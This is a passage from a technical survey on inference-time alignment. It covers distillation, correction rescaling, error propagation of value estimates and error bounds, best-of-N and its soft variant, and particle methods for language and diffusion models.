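Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2025), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, prove that an idealised form of fine-tuning converges to the optimum at a linear rate from any starting point. Their method, policy iteration, alternates between computing the value of the current control and using that value to improve the control. A linear rate means that each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were one half, ten rounds would reduce the error about a thousandfold.

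The result assumes a DDPM sampler as the base model, a control that enters the dynamics linearly, and a KL penalty. The penalty helps by limiting the number of local optima in a step. In a single Gaussian step with variance s², the objective has only one peak if β/s² exceeds the strongest upward curvature of the value function. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu prove that the control and the value stay smooth throughout training, which many earlier analyses assumed. They also extend the framework to controls with a finite number of parameters. The rate is measured in rounds of policy iteration, so it can't be used to work out how many pictures or gradient steps a large network would need for one round.

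### Distilling a steered sampler

A developer who has a steered sampler can train a student network to imitate it. There are two ways to choose the training samples, and they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions.

In the first method, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict their tokens, which minimises KL(teacher ‖ student). In the second, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its steered next-token probabilities at each position. Adding up the token-level divergences from student to teacher gives KL(student ‖ teacher) for whole answers. If the teacher uses exact values, it samples from p⋆, and the identity J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p⋆) makes the second method equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the student receives a separate signal for every token and every alternative to it.

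Both directions have the same optimum if the student can represent the teacher exactly. They give different results when the student is too small, as in the earlier example where a constant push had to imitate two clusters, and when training stops early. Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the base model and 1/2 under the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of the base model with one adjustable logit per output. When the samples come from the teacher, the initial gradient on that output's logit is its probability under the teacher minus its probability under the student, about 0.5. When they come from the student, the gradient is about 0.0001, because the student almost never writes the output. If a student learns from its own samples and training stops early, the rare, high-reward outputs are therefore the first it fails to learn.

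The student also copies the teacher's bias, though not all of its noise. An image model trained by regression on estimated pushes learns their average at each noisy picture, so random errors cancel but the bias remains. For example, with DOIT and two runs per step, the student learns only half the correct push for a mild reward, however long it trains.

A method can be called distillation even if it has no steered teacher. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* proposes a way to steer a frozen model and a training method called Distilled Variational Optimal Control. The training method takes a finished picture, moves it up the reward gradient in two small steps within a fixed distance, and trains LoRA weights so that the sampler ends closer to the improved picture. The distance limit replaces the KL penalty, so the steering and training methods have different objectives. After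 20 updates on the image model Z-Image-Turbo, scores rose on the main preference measure and four others. Agreement with the caption stayed close to the base model's, and a separate measure of image quality declined.

### Recovering the correction and changing its strength

A tuned model and its base model together contain the correction, so a user can extract it and apply more or less of it without further training. For whole outputs, the arithmetic is exact. The log-ratio log(p⋆(x)/p(x)) equals r(x)/β − log Z, and multiplying it by w gives

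p(x) ( p⋆(x)/p(x) )^w ∝ p(x) exp( w r(x)/β )

This is the tilted distribution at temperature β/w. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this relation to explore many temperatures after training at only one.

A sampler, however, has to work token by token, and the natural rule is to use the logits

ℓ_base + w ( ℓ_tuned − ℓ_base )

This changes the probability of each token by a factor proportional to h(sa)^w, where h is the h-function at the original temperature. The exact correction at temperature β/w is proportional to E_p[ exp(w r/β) | sa ]. The first expression averages exp(r/β) and then raises the result to the power w, while the exact correction takes the power before averaging. They agree when w is 0 or 1, or when the token determines the reward. In the two-token example, doubling the log-ratios of the model tuned at β = 1 gives BB a probability of 0.865, compared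 with 0.893 for exact steering at β = 0.5.

The gap can be much larger for right-or-wrong rewards. At β = 0.1, exact steering weights a partial solution with a 50% chance of success about 50 times as heavily as one with a 1% chance. At β = 0.05 the factor is still about 50, because failures already had almost no weight at β = 0.1. Doubling the log-ratio squares the factor to about 2,500, so the sampler almost never takes routes that the tilted distribution would still use.

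Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, apply the same idea to images. At each step their sampler moves with the velocity

v_base + w ( v_tuned − v_base )

They describe this as mathematically equivalent to changing the KL coefficient from β to β/w. Their argument concerns the end of generation, when the noisy picture is almost finished and the scores of the two models combine as required. At earlier times, the sampler needs the gradient of the h-function for the new temperature, which generally differs from w times the old gradient. The two are equal for Brownian motion with a linear reward, but with the reward −x²/2, doubling the old gradient reduces the variance of the end points to 0.29, while the tilted distribution at half the temperature has a variance of 0.33.

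With two possible outcomes, such as a red or a blue bicycle, the error has a formula if the sampler is memoryless and takes small steps. Let p₀ be the base model's chance of red and let k = exp(reward gap/β) − 1. For w other than 1/2, the rescaled sampler draws red with probability

[ 1 − (1 + k p₀)^(1−2w) ] / [ 1 − (1 + k)^(1−2w) ]

For a reward gap of 2β and w = 2, this gives:

| Red under the base model | Tuned model | Correction doubled | Exact, at β/2 |
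|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 17% | 36% |
| 10% | 45% | 77% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% | 98.9% | 98.2% |

Jin and colleagues tested their claim on a one-dimensional model with two clusters, with 30% of the probability in the right one, and a mild reward for larger values. The samples closely matched the predicted tilted distributions. But at w = 2, the two-outcome formula puts about 92% on the right and the exact tilt puts 93% there, so this test could hardly have detected the error. In their experiments with image models, larger w generally raised the preference scores, so w is useful for adjusting the strength of alignment, even though β/w is only an approximate temperature. A w above 1 also enlarges any mistakes that the tuned model made during training.

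Rescaling requires both models at every step. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that this roughly doubles decoding time and memory for text, and avoids the overhead by distillation. It uses the combined logits as the teacher and trains a single student by minimising KL(student ‖ teacher) at each token. The student runs at the speed of one model, but the rescaling strength is fixed again, and the student inherits the gap between the rescaled sampler and the tilted distribution at β/w.

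## How errors in the value estimate spread

A steered sampler uses its value estimate at each of the H steps, so small errors can add up. Whether they do depends partly on their size and partly on whether the estimates at successive steps agree.

### The distribution that the sampler really draws from

Let ĥ be an estimate of h. At a partial output s, the sampler multiplies the base probability of each token a by ĥ(sa) and divides by

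m(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) ĥ(sa)

which is the base model's average of the estimate after the next token. Multiplying the H steps together, and pairing each ĥ(s_t) with the m(s_t) of the same state, gives the probability of a finished answer x:

q(x) = p(x) · ĥ(x)/ĥ(s₀) · [ ĥ(s₀)/m(s₀) ] · [ ĥ(s₁)/m(s₁) ] · … · [ ĥ(s_{H−1})/m(s_{H−1}) ]

For a consistent estimate, m(s) = ĥ(s) at every state, so all the brackets equal 1. If ĥ is also right for finished answers, q is the tilted distribution. For an inconsistent estimate, the brackets stay in the product and generally differ from one answer to the next.

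Taking logarithms turns them into a change of reward. The sampler behaves like an exact one whose reward is

β log ĥ(x) + β Σ_t log( ĥ(s_t)/m(s_t) )

with the sum running over the states between the prompt and the finished answer. An answer gains reward at each state whose estimate exceeds the average of the estimates one token later, and loses reward where the estimate falls short of that average. The estimate at the prompt cancels out. So does any error that multiplies ĥ by the same number at all prefixes of a given length.

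This formula explains two distortions from earlier sections. When the estimate is the exponential of the expected reward, its value at a state is never higher than the average estimate one token later, so answers lose weight at every state where the outcome is still uncertain. In the two-token example, ĥ(B) = 2.24 and m(B) = 3, so both answers that begin with B lose a quarter of their weight relative to those that begin with A. Grammar masking has the opposite effect. It sets ĥ = 1 wherever a valid ending exists, so m(s) is the chance that the next token is allowed, and answers gain weight by passing through states where the mask removes a lot of probability.

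### Three letters and a 10% error

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which a small error ruins the output distribution. The base model chooses each of H letters from a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable only if it contains no c. After t letters, the exact h is (2/3)^(H−t) if the prefix contains no c, and zero otherwise. Exact steering therefore picks a or b with equal probability at every step.

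Suppose the estimate is exact except when the latest letter is an a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler still never writes a c, but it picks an a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, this is 0.524 instead of 0.5.

After any prefix without a c, m(s) is 1.05 times the exact h. The bracket is therefore 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 = 0.952 after a b. An answer's probability is off by the product of these numbers, which depends on how many a's it contains. Over 400 letters, the exact sampler writes 200 a's on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The flawed sampler writes 209.5 on average, with almost the same standard deviation. The shift in the mean grows like εH, but the natural spread grows like √H, so the total variation distance grows like ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1:

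| Length H | Total variation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

To keep the distance fixed, a developer whose answers become 100 times longer needs value estimates that are 10 times more accurate.

Every answer from the flawed sampler is acceptable, so a test that measured only reward would not detect the error. But the error narrows the range of answers. With ε = 1 and H = 400, the sampler gives every answer with 200 or fewer a's less than a ten-billionth of its correct probability, and those answers make up half of the target distribution.

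### A value that arrives one token late

In a second example from the same paper, steering with an inaccurate value estimate has no effect. The base model writes H bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s and β = 1/H, so each 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e. With exact steering, the model writes a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, at every step.

Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the exact value of the prefix one bit shorter. This estimate is never off by more than a factor of 2. But when the sampler compares the two possible next bits, both get the same estimate, because the estimate does not depend on that bit. The weights cancel, and the steered model is identical to the base model. Its score, the average reward minus the KL penalty, is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for exact steering. For 100 bits, the steered model's total variation distance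 from the target is about 0.99.

The estimate contains nearly all the information that exact steering needs. One step later, it shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but by then a sampler that only moves forward cannot change it. (A sampler that can delete tokens can use this information, and the next section describes one.)

Delays like this can arise in training. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* includes a task in which the true value at many positions depends on whether the number of earlier 1s is odd or even, a pattern that is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn by gradient descent. At other positions, the text reveals the answer. A network trained on such data tends to recognise a good or bad choice only after the text has revealed it.

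### Consistent estimates do not amplify error

Suppose that ĥ is within a factor κ of h at every prefix and is also consistent. All the brackets then equal 1, and the only errors left are those at the two ends:

q(x)/p⋆(x) = [ ĥ(x)/h(x) ] · [ h(s₀)/ĥ(s₀) ]

The bound no longer depends on the length of the answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that the total variation distance is at most √(2 log κ), which is 0.44 for κ = 1.1. The ratio above gives a tighter bound here. It lies between 1/1.21 and 1.21, so no answer's probability is off by more than 21% and the total variation distance is below 0.11. The inconsistent estimate in the three-letter example was just as accurate at every prefix, but its total variation distance reached 0.37 at 400 letters.

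This result matters when choosing between a separate value network and values read from a fine-tuned model. The ratio of a tuned model's probability to the base model's is always consistent, but nothing guarantees consistency in a network that learns values by regression. The paper offers this as an explanation for an earlier empirical finding that values implied by a tuned model guide individual tokens better than values trained explicitly.

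But the guarantee requires the ratio for a whole prefix to be accurate, and that ratio is a product of one factor per token. The flawed three-letter sampler is a language model, so its implied values q(s)/p(s) are perfectly consistent. Each of its token probabilities is off by less than 5%, but over 400 a's in a row these errors multiply to a factor of about 120 million, which makes κ so large that the guarantee is worthless. Consistency doesn't prevent this buildup; it only means that the accumulated error is already visible in the value estimate. Training that makes each token probability nearly right can therefore still leave the implied values far off for long answers.

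Consistency also holds only for the base model that appears in the ratio. Suppose that a small base model chooses A or B with equal probability and its tuned version chooses A 80% of the time. The ratios are then 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. They average 1 under the small base model but 1.48 under a large model that chooses A 90% of the time. Steering the large model with the small model's log-ratios, as in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, therefore reintroduces the brackets. Applying the ratios to the small base model only reproduces its tuned version, which a developer could sample directly.

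### Error bounds for text

Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence by 2H times the largest logit error. This bound also applies to steering, where an error of e in the soft value is a logit error of e/β.

The bound is very loose when the errors are small. If no logit is off by more than δ, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence of a single step to δ²/2. Adding up the steps gives

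KL(p⋆ ‖ q) ≤ H δ²/2, and total variation ≤ δ√H/2

In the three-letter example with 400 letters, the largest logit error, excluding the forbidden c, is log 1.1, or 0.095. The KL divergence is 0.45, compared with 1.8 for the squared bound and 76 for Blondel and colleagues' linear bound. For 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the squared bound limits the total variation distance to at most 0.05, while the linear bound gives no useful limit. The squared bound also shows that errors of a given maximum size can't cause faster growth than the √H growth in the example.

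Both bounds assume that the estimate is accurate for every possible text, including texts that no sampler would ever write. Training can't establish that. At best it shows that the error is small on average over the base model's outputs. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, start from this weaker assumption. They suppose that r/β always lies between −B and B, and they prove

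total variation ≤ (e^{2B}/2) · √( Σ_t average squared error of V/β at step t )

where the averages run over the base model's states. The theorem covers text as well as diffusion models with a finite number of steps. For an image model, it assumes that the sampler also reweights the starting noise, so the initial value function bias does not arise.

The factor in front is about 3.7 for B = 1 and 11,000 for B = 5. B = 5 is not extreme, since a reward of 0 or 1 with β = 0.1 gives r/β a range of 10, which becomes −5 to 5 after subtracting a constant. If a network's typical error in V/β is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the bound is 0.04 for B = 1 and 110 for B = 5. The bound for B = 5 is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

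The exponential comes from two places in the proof. The KL divergence between the exact and the estimated process is a sum over steps, and each term is an average over states the exact process visits. Madhow and colleagues know the error only at states the base model visits, and the exact process may visit a state up to e^{2B} times as often. Within each step, the reweighting can also concentrate on next states that are rare under the base model, which gives another e^{2B}. Taking the square root at the end leaves one factor of e^{2B}. Both factors are worst cases and may be much smaller for a typical reward.

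*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sampler that steers at only I points during generation. At each point it draws M candidates from the base model and picks one in proportion to its estimated h. If every estimate is within ε of the true h, the paper's total variation bound grows in proportion to I · (ε + 1/√M), ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the reward. Li and colleagues warn against concluding from this that it is best to steer just once, on finished answers, because the bound assumes the same ε at every point and real errors may vary between stages of generation.

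### Error bounds for diffusion models

For an image model with exact drift correction u = σ²∇ log h and estimated correction û, Girsanov's theorem gives the divergence between the two sets of paths exactly:

KL(exact paths ‖ steered paths) = E ∫₀¹ |û − u|² / (2σ²) dt

where the average is over exactly steered paths from the same starting distribution. The divergence between the finished pictures can't be larger. For Brownian motion with reward 2x, an added drift of 2.2 instead of 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 and moves the average end point by 0.2, which is a total variation distance of 0.08. Doubling the number of simulation steps does not change these numbers, because the integral measures error over time and not per step.

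Chang and colleagues turn this into a bound that uses training error. They replace the average over steered paths with one over base-model paths, which multiplies the squared guidance error by the ratio of the largest final weight to the smallest. In Madhow and colleagues' notation this ratio is again e^{2B}, or about 22,000 for a reward of 0 or 1 with β = 0.1. The same ratio multiplies the base network's squared error in the score, so a base model that is good enough for ordinary sampling may not be good enough for strong steering, even with a perfect value function. Two other terms in the bound account for the finite step size and the use of plain Gaussian starting noise.

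The Girsanov integral depends on the error in the slope of log h, which can be large even when the error in log h is tiny, as in Chang and colleagues' example of sin(nx)/n. The integral measures the divergence between whole paths, so it can overstate the error in the finished pictures. For a Brownian motion where sin(nx)/n is the only error in log h, the path divergence approaches 0.25 as n grows, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.35. But the distribution of end points approaches the correct one, because the particle crosses so many ripples that their pushes cancel. Errors that push in the same direction over a wide region do not cancel.

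| Bound | Error that must be small | Where it must be small | Growth with the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blondel and colleagues | Largest logit error | Every text | KL grows like H |
| Madhow and colleagues | Average squared error of V/β | Base model's states | Total variation grows like √H |
| Li and colleagues | Largest error of h | Every state | Total variation grows like the number of guidance steps |
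| Chang and colleagues | Average squared error of the drift | Base model's paths | No growth, apart from discretisation error |

### When a small average error is not enough

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that a value estimate can have tiny error by several natural measures and still be useless to any efficient sampler, not just the simple token-by-token one.

Regression usually controls the difference between ĥ and h, but that difference has to be small compared with Z, the average weight for the prompt. Suppose that only one string of 40 bits is acceptable and the base model picks each bit at random, so Z is about one in a trillion. After 20 correct bits, the exact h is about one in a million. An estimate that is zero for the first 20 bits and exact after that is therefore never off by more than one in a million. But it gives no guidance until the sampler has guessed 20 bits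 correctly, which takes about a million attempts.

Measuring the ratio of ĥ to h avoids this problem of scale, but averaging the ratio over the base model's prefixes can hide errors on prefixes that the base model rarely writes. Suppose an answer needs an opening of 20 zeros, and the target gives half of its probability to one particular ending after that opening. An estimate that treats all endings alike is badly wrong after the opening. But the base model writes the opening only once in a million answers, so the average ratio differs from 1 by only about one millionth. A sampler steered by this estimate writes the opening every time, then picks the favoured ending about once in a million attempts instead of half the time.

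The strongest of these results concerns the average squared error of the soft value itself, the quantity in Madhow and colleagues' bound. It holds even if the error is small on both the base model's prefixes and the target's. The construction uses a secret string of bits. The base model almost always starts with 1 and writes the other bits at random. The target starts with 0 half the time, and after a 0 it almost always continues with the secret string. The estimate is exact after a 1. After a 0, it gives every prefix the value of the secret string's prefix of the same length, so it gives no information about which string is secret.

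For 100 bits, the construction sets the base model's chance of starting with 0 at one in 100 million. The typical (root-mean-square) error in V/β is then at most 0.09 over the base model's prefixes and 0.013 over the target's. Errors are huge for prefixes that start with 0 and then depart from the secret string, but both models rarely produce such prefixes, because the base model rarely starts with 0 and the target rarely departs from the string. The target gives almost half of its probability to a single answer. Any sampler that relies only on this estimate and the base model's probabilities gives that answer a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰ for some choice of the secret string, no matter how long it runs. The theorem does not cover samplers that can also check the true reward of finished answers. The paper suggests that these would need an impractical number of checks but does not prove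 it.

Madhow and colleagues prove that the total variation distance goes to zero as the average squared error does. The construction is consistent with their theorem because B grows with H. Rewards stay between 0 and 1, but β shrinks slightly faster than 1/H. At 100 bits, β is about 0.00027 and B is about 1,800, so the factor e^{2B} has about 1,600 digits. If B were fixed, no state could be more than e^{2B} times as common under the target as under the base model, so the construction would be impossible for long answers.

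The main practical question is whether r/β stays bounded as answers get longer. It does for a single right-or-wrong reward at β = 0.1, so a sufficiently small average error is enough, though the required accuracy may be out of reach. If the reward adds up over tokens, r/β can grow with the length. Very small values of β are also a problem. Kang, Feng and colleagues used β = 0.0005 for VIMPO, which corresponds to B = 1,000 for a reward of 0 or 1. A hard constraint makes B infinite, so the bound no longer applies.

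*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also gives a sufficient condition for its backtracking sampler to work. The condition is that ĥ/h and h/ĥ both average close to 1 over the target's prefixes. The second ratio becomes very large wherever the estimate is far too low, so a few severe underestimates on good prefixes are enough to violate the condition. The condition is not sufficient for simple steering, which fails with the three-letter estimate even though that estimate satisfies the condition at every length.

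### Training on one set of states, steering through another

Several of these failures have a common cause, distribution shift, which occurs when a network is trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. A value network is usually trained on prefixes that the base model wrote. Exact steering multiplies the probability of reaching a prefix s by h(s)/Z, so an error at s matters h(s)/Z times as much as it does under the base model.

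If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, with a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, then Z = 221. A prefix from which the base model succeeds half the time has h = 11,014, so steering makes it h/Z ≈ 50 times as common. If the base model writes this prefix once in 10,000 answers, a training set of 10,000 answers contains it about once, while the steered model writes it about once in 200 answers. The network therefore has the least data on promising prefixes, which make up much of what the steered model writes. Because h never exceeds 22,026, no prefix for this problem can become more than about 100 times as common, far less than the factor of 22,026 that the general bound allows.

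An imperfect estimate causes a second shift, because the sampler picks tokens with overestimated values too often. Suppose that many tokens are equally good and that the network's errors in V/β are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Weighting a normal distribution by the exponential of its variable raises the mean by the variance, so the tokens that the sampler picks have an average error of +0.25. The effect accumulates over a long answer. Each step adds 0.125 to the KL divergence, and after 100 steps the total variation distance from the target is about 0.99. The average reward doesn't change in this example, because all the tokens are equally good. When some tokens are bad, picking overestimated ones too often lowers the reward.

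Image models have this problem too. *VaLoP* (2026) describes StitchVM, which learns values from noisy copies of dataset images with an empty prompt, although the sampler uses those values on images generated for a particular caption. Another method, AGF, removes this mismatch by training a guidance network on the generator's own steered paths. However, its training target is the reward gradient at the one image where each path ends, rather than an average over all the images that could follow. In *VaLoP*'s tests on a problem with a known exact value and on the image model SD3.5, errors in the value gradient grew with the noise level, so the guidance is least reliable early in generation. *VaLoP* addresses this by evaluating the value at a less noisy state and carrying the gradient back from there.

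For text, Zhou and colleagues' second round of data collection addresses the shift by training the value network on prefixes that the steered model wrote. Fine-tuning by policy gradient similarly learns from the current model's own answers throughout training. If an error leads the model to a bad kind of answer, that answer appears in the next batch with a low reward. A frozen value network is not corrected this way during generation.

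## Correcting value errors with extra sampling

A steered sampler cannot undo a step it chose because of a bad value estimate. But the reward of a finished output can often be computed exactly, for example by a program that checks an answer. A sampler that generates more than it returns can use this reward to correct the resulting errors. With enough computation, a frozen model with an imperfect value estimate can come as close as desired to the tilted distribution, the target of KL-penalised fine-tuning. The amount of computation needed varies enormously between methods.

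### Rejection sampling and coverage

Rejection sampling accepts or discards complete answers from the base model, so it needs no value estimate. The expected number of draws per accepted answer is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is the largest value of p⋆(x)/p(x) over all answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* calls this the sequence-level coverage coefficient. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, the reward is 0 or 1, and β = 0.1, the coefficient is about 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of draws is exponential in the range of the reward divided by β. For a range of 1 and β = 0.05, up to 485 million draws may be needed.

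The coefficient can also grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In the earlier three-letter example, an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. The base model therefore writes an acceptable answer of H letters with probability (2/3)^H. For 40 letters, rejection sampling needs about 11 million complete answers.

If h is known, the sampler can apply the same test to each token. It proposes a token a from the base model and accepts it with probability h(sa)/(C h(s)), where C is the largest value of p⋆(a | s)/p(a | s) for a single token. Here C = 1.5, so each letter takes 1.5 proposals on average and the whole answer takes 60. Both procedures sample exactly from p⋆. But if an estimate replaces h, the token-by-token test reproduces all the distortions of simple steering. The whole-answer test is unaffected because it never uses the estimate.

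### Best-of-N and its soft version

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N complete answers. It has no temperature, and in general it does not sample from a tilted distribution. In the earlier example with three answers about the sky, best-of-4 returns the curt, decent and excellent answers with probabilities 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34, and no value of β reproduces these probabilities. As N grows, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer almost every time.

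A small change restores the target. Soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, quote a bound on its distance from the tilted distribution:

KL(p⋆ ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log( 1 + Var_p[ exp(r/β) ] / (n Z²) )

For the three answers at β = 1, the variance divided by Z² is 0.94, so the bound is 0.21 for n = 4 and 0.009 for n = 100. For the problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, this ratio is 98 at β = 0.1. Soft best-of-n then returns a correct answer 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500, compared with 99.6% for the tilted distribution.

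Geuter and colleagues use the same weighting so that a small model can write the candidates for a large one. They add β log(p_large(x)/p_small(x)) to each candidate's reward, which corrects for sampling from the small model instead of the large one. To score a candidate, the large model only computes probabilities for finished text, which is much faster than writing it. They apply this to one reasoning step at a time, and the large model rewrites steps that score too low. This reduced the total running time by up to 28%. Because the scores are for partial solutions, the target for whole answers is p⋆ only if those scores are the soft values.

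### When more samples make the answer worse

All these methods rely on the final reward, and a learned reward model has errors. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. Best-of-N then picks a correct answer 89% of the time for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100. This falls to 90% for N = 1,000 and 37% for N = 10,000, because the candidates are more likely to include one of the flawed answers.

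Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the base model's answers, let true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and compare best-of-N with some better model π. Let C be the average of π(x)/p(x) over answers from π, which measures how well the base model covers them. Once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true reward is at most, up to constants,

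C log(1/ε)/N + √N ε

The first term falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows, because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely as under the base model, so rare errors matter more. With the best choice of N, the shortfall shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the proven lower bound for every algorithm is proportional to √C ε. Best-of-N comes close to the lower bound only if π(x)/p(x) is bounded for every answer, not just on average.

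The KL-tilted target gives some protection, but not always enough. In the example, suppose that β = 0.1, correct answers score 1, and wrong answers other than the flawed ones score 0. If the flawed answers score 1.05, they make up less than 0.1% of the tilted distribution, so soft best-of-n is safe however many answers it draws, but if they score 2, they make up 92% of the distribution.

Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, under which an answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, rather than exponentially. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the flawed answers that score 2 make up only 0.15% of the target. Rejection sampling also needs fewer draws, roughly the range of the reward divided by the penalty strength. This target differs from p⋆, so the method is more robust but no longer equals KL-penalised fine-tuning.

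They tested it with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates per question. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the chi-squared results use the penalty strength that worked best in each case. If a program checks answers without error, ε is zero and extra samples do no harm.

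### Particle methods: weighting and resampling

Best-of-N spends as much on hopeless openings as on promising ones. A particle method, or sequential Monte Carlo, runs N partial answers (particles) side by side and uses the value estimate ĥ to move computation towards the promising ones. Each step has three parts:

1. Every particle s adds a token a drawn from some proposal distribution q(a | s), which may be the base model or a steered version of it.
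2. The particle receives the weight w = p(a | s) ĥ(sa) / ( q(a | s) ĥ(s) ).
3. The sampler draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Good particles get copied, bad ones disappear, and all weights return to 1.

At the last token, the sampler replaces ĥ(x) with the exact exp(r(x)/β). Multiplying the weights along a complete answer then cancels every intermediate estimate:

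w₁ w₂ … w_H = p(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / ( q(x) ĥ(s₀) )

An answer's probability under the proposal, multiplied by its total weight, is therefore proportional to its tilted probability, however inaccurate the estimates along the way were.

If the proposal is the steered sampler, the weight at each step is m(s)/ĥ(s), where m(s) is the value estimate after the next token, averaged over the base model's distribution for that token. This is the inverse of the factor by which an inconsistent estimate distorts simple steering. In the three-letter example with a 10% error, particles ending in a get a weight of 0.95 and those ending in b get 1.05, so resampling removes the surplus of a's.

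*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* points out that the weights also give an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of particles. The output distribution, however, is correct only in the limit of many particles. With one particle, resampling does nothing, so the output is a sample from the proposal. In the two-token example, with the base model as the proposal and exact values for the weights, the probability of BB is 0.25 with one particle and 0.41 with two, and it approaches the target of 0.625 as the number of particles grows.

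Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error for a finite number of particles. They use the base model as the proposal and assume that p⋆(a | s)/p(a | s) never exceeds C for any token. They also assume that, at each length, the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution of prefixes and the one implied by ĥ is at most D. Then

total variation ≤ H √( C (D + 1) / N )

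The accuracy condition averages over the target's prefixes, so it allows some large errors on prefixes that the target rarely produces. In the three-letter example with 400 letters, C = 1.5 and D is only 0.002, but the bound still requires about 24 million particles to get the total variation distance below 0.1. The true requirement may be much lower, although Golowich and colleagues prove that the method can need on the order of √H particles even with exact values, when a single steered particle would be exact. Resampling compares the particles with each other, so it may discard one only because others happened to get higher weights.

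The repair applies the token-by-token rejection test to each extension, so that each new token follows the steered distribution regardless of the other particles. The factor H in the bound then becomes a sum of value errors over the steps, which is zero for exact values. In the three-letter example, about 36,000 particles are now enough to guarantee a distance below 0.1, fewer than before. Some growth with length is unavoidable. If ĥ is only within a constant factor of h, the number of particles must grow almost as fast as log H for any particle method that selects prefixes without looking ahead.

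### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for text

The value estimate in a particle method is often called a twist function, because it twists the distribution of partial answers toward the final target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains twist functions for language models by contrastive twist learning. This method raises the estimate on prefixes of answers from the tilted distribution and lowers it on prefixes the current estimate favours too strongly. Exact samples from the tilted distribution are usually unavailable, so the method approximates them by weighting its own samples.

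The same paper uses the weights to check samplers. Because the estimate of Z is unbiased, its logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. One exact sample from the target also gives an upper bound. With both bounds, a developer can estimate the KL divergence between a steered or fine-tuned model and the tilted distribution, in either direction, as well as measuring the model's reward.

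Golowich and colleagues tested their theory on a task where the right answer is known. The base distribution is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt, so h is the ratio of a prefix's probabilities under the two prompts. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose with the error of the value estimate and with the distance between the two distributions. The sampling error fell as they increased the number of particles from 2 to 128, and the method did better than best-of-N throughout.

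Golowich and colleagues also steered a small Qwen2.5 model on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a separate 7-billion-parameter network to score partial solutions. At the end they kept the particle with the highest score. Over 100 runs per problem, 32 particles were at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But in a test on ten of the problems, making the scores more extreme often raised accuracy while moving the implied distribution further from the target. They suspect that extreme scores remove bad partial solutions more reliably but also lose some kinds of correct solution. High accuracy on such problems is therefore weak evidence that the sampler matches p⋆.

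### Feynman–Kac steering for diffusion models

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies particles to images under the name Feynman–Kac steering. Each particle is a noisy picture, and a positive number called a potential replaces the weight at each step. The designer may choose any potentials whose product along a complete path is exp(r/β). Ratios of successive value estimates satisfy this condition if the first potential is ĥ(x₀) and the last estimate is the exact final weight. A common estimate that takes little compute is the reward of the predicted clean picture, which DPS also uses. The bias of this estimate affects which particles survive at intermediate steps, but its effect on the final distribution disappears as the number of particles grows.

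The first potential also corrects the initial value function bias. If each particle starts from its own random noise, resampling favours starting noise with a high estimated value, as the tilted distribution requires.

*SteerX* (2025) uses the method to generate three-dimensional scenes, and *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts it to flow matching, with or without noise in the sampler. Noise matters after resampling because copies of a picture stay identical if the remaining steps are deterministic.

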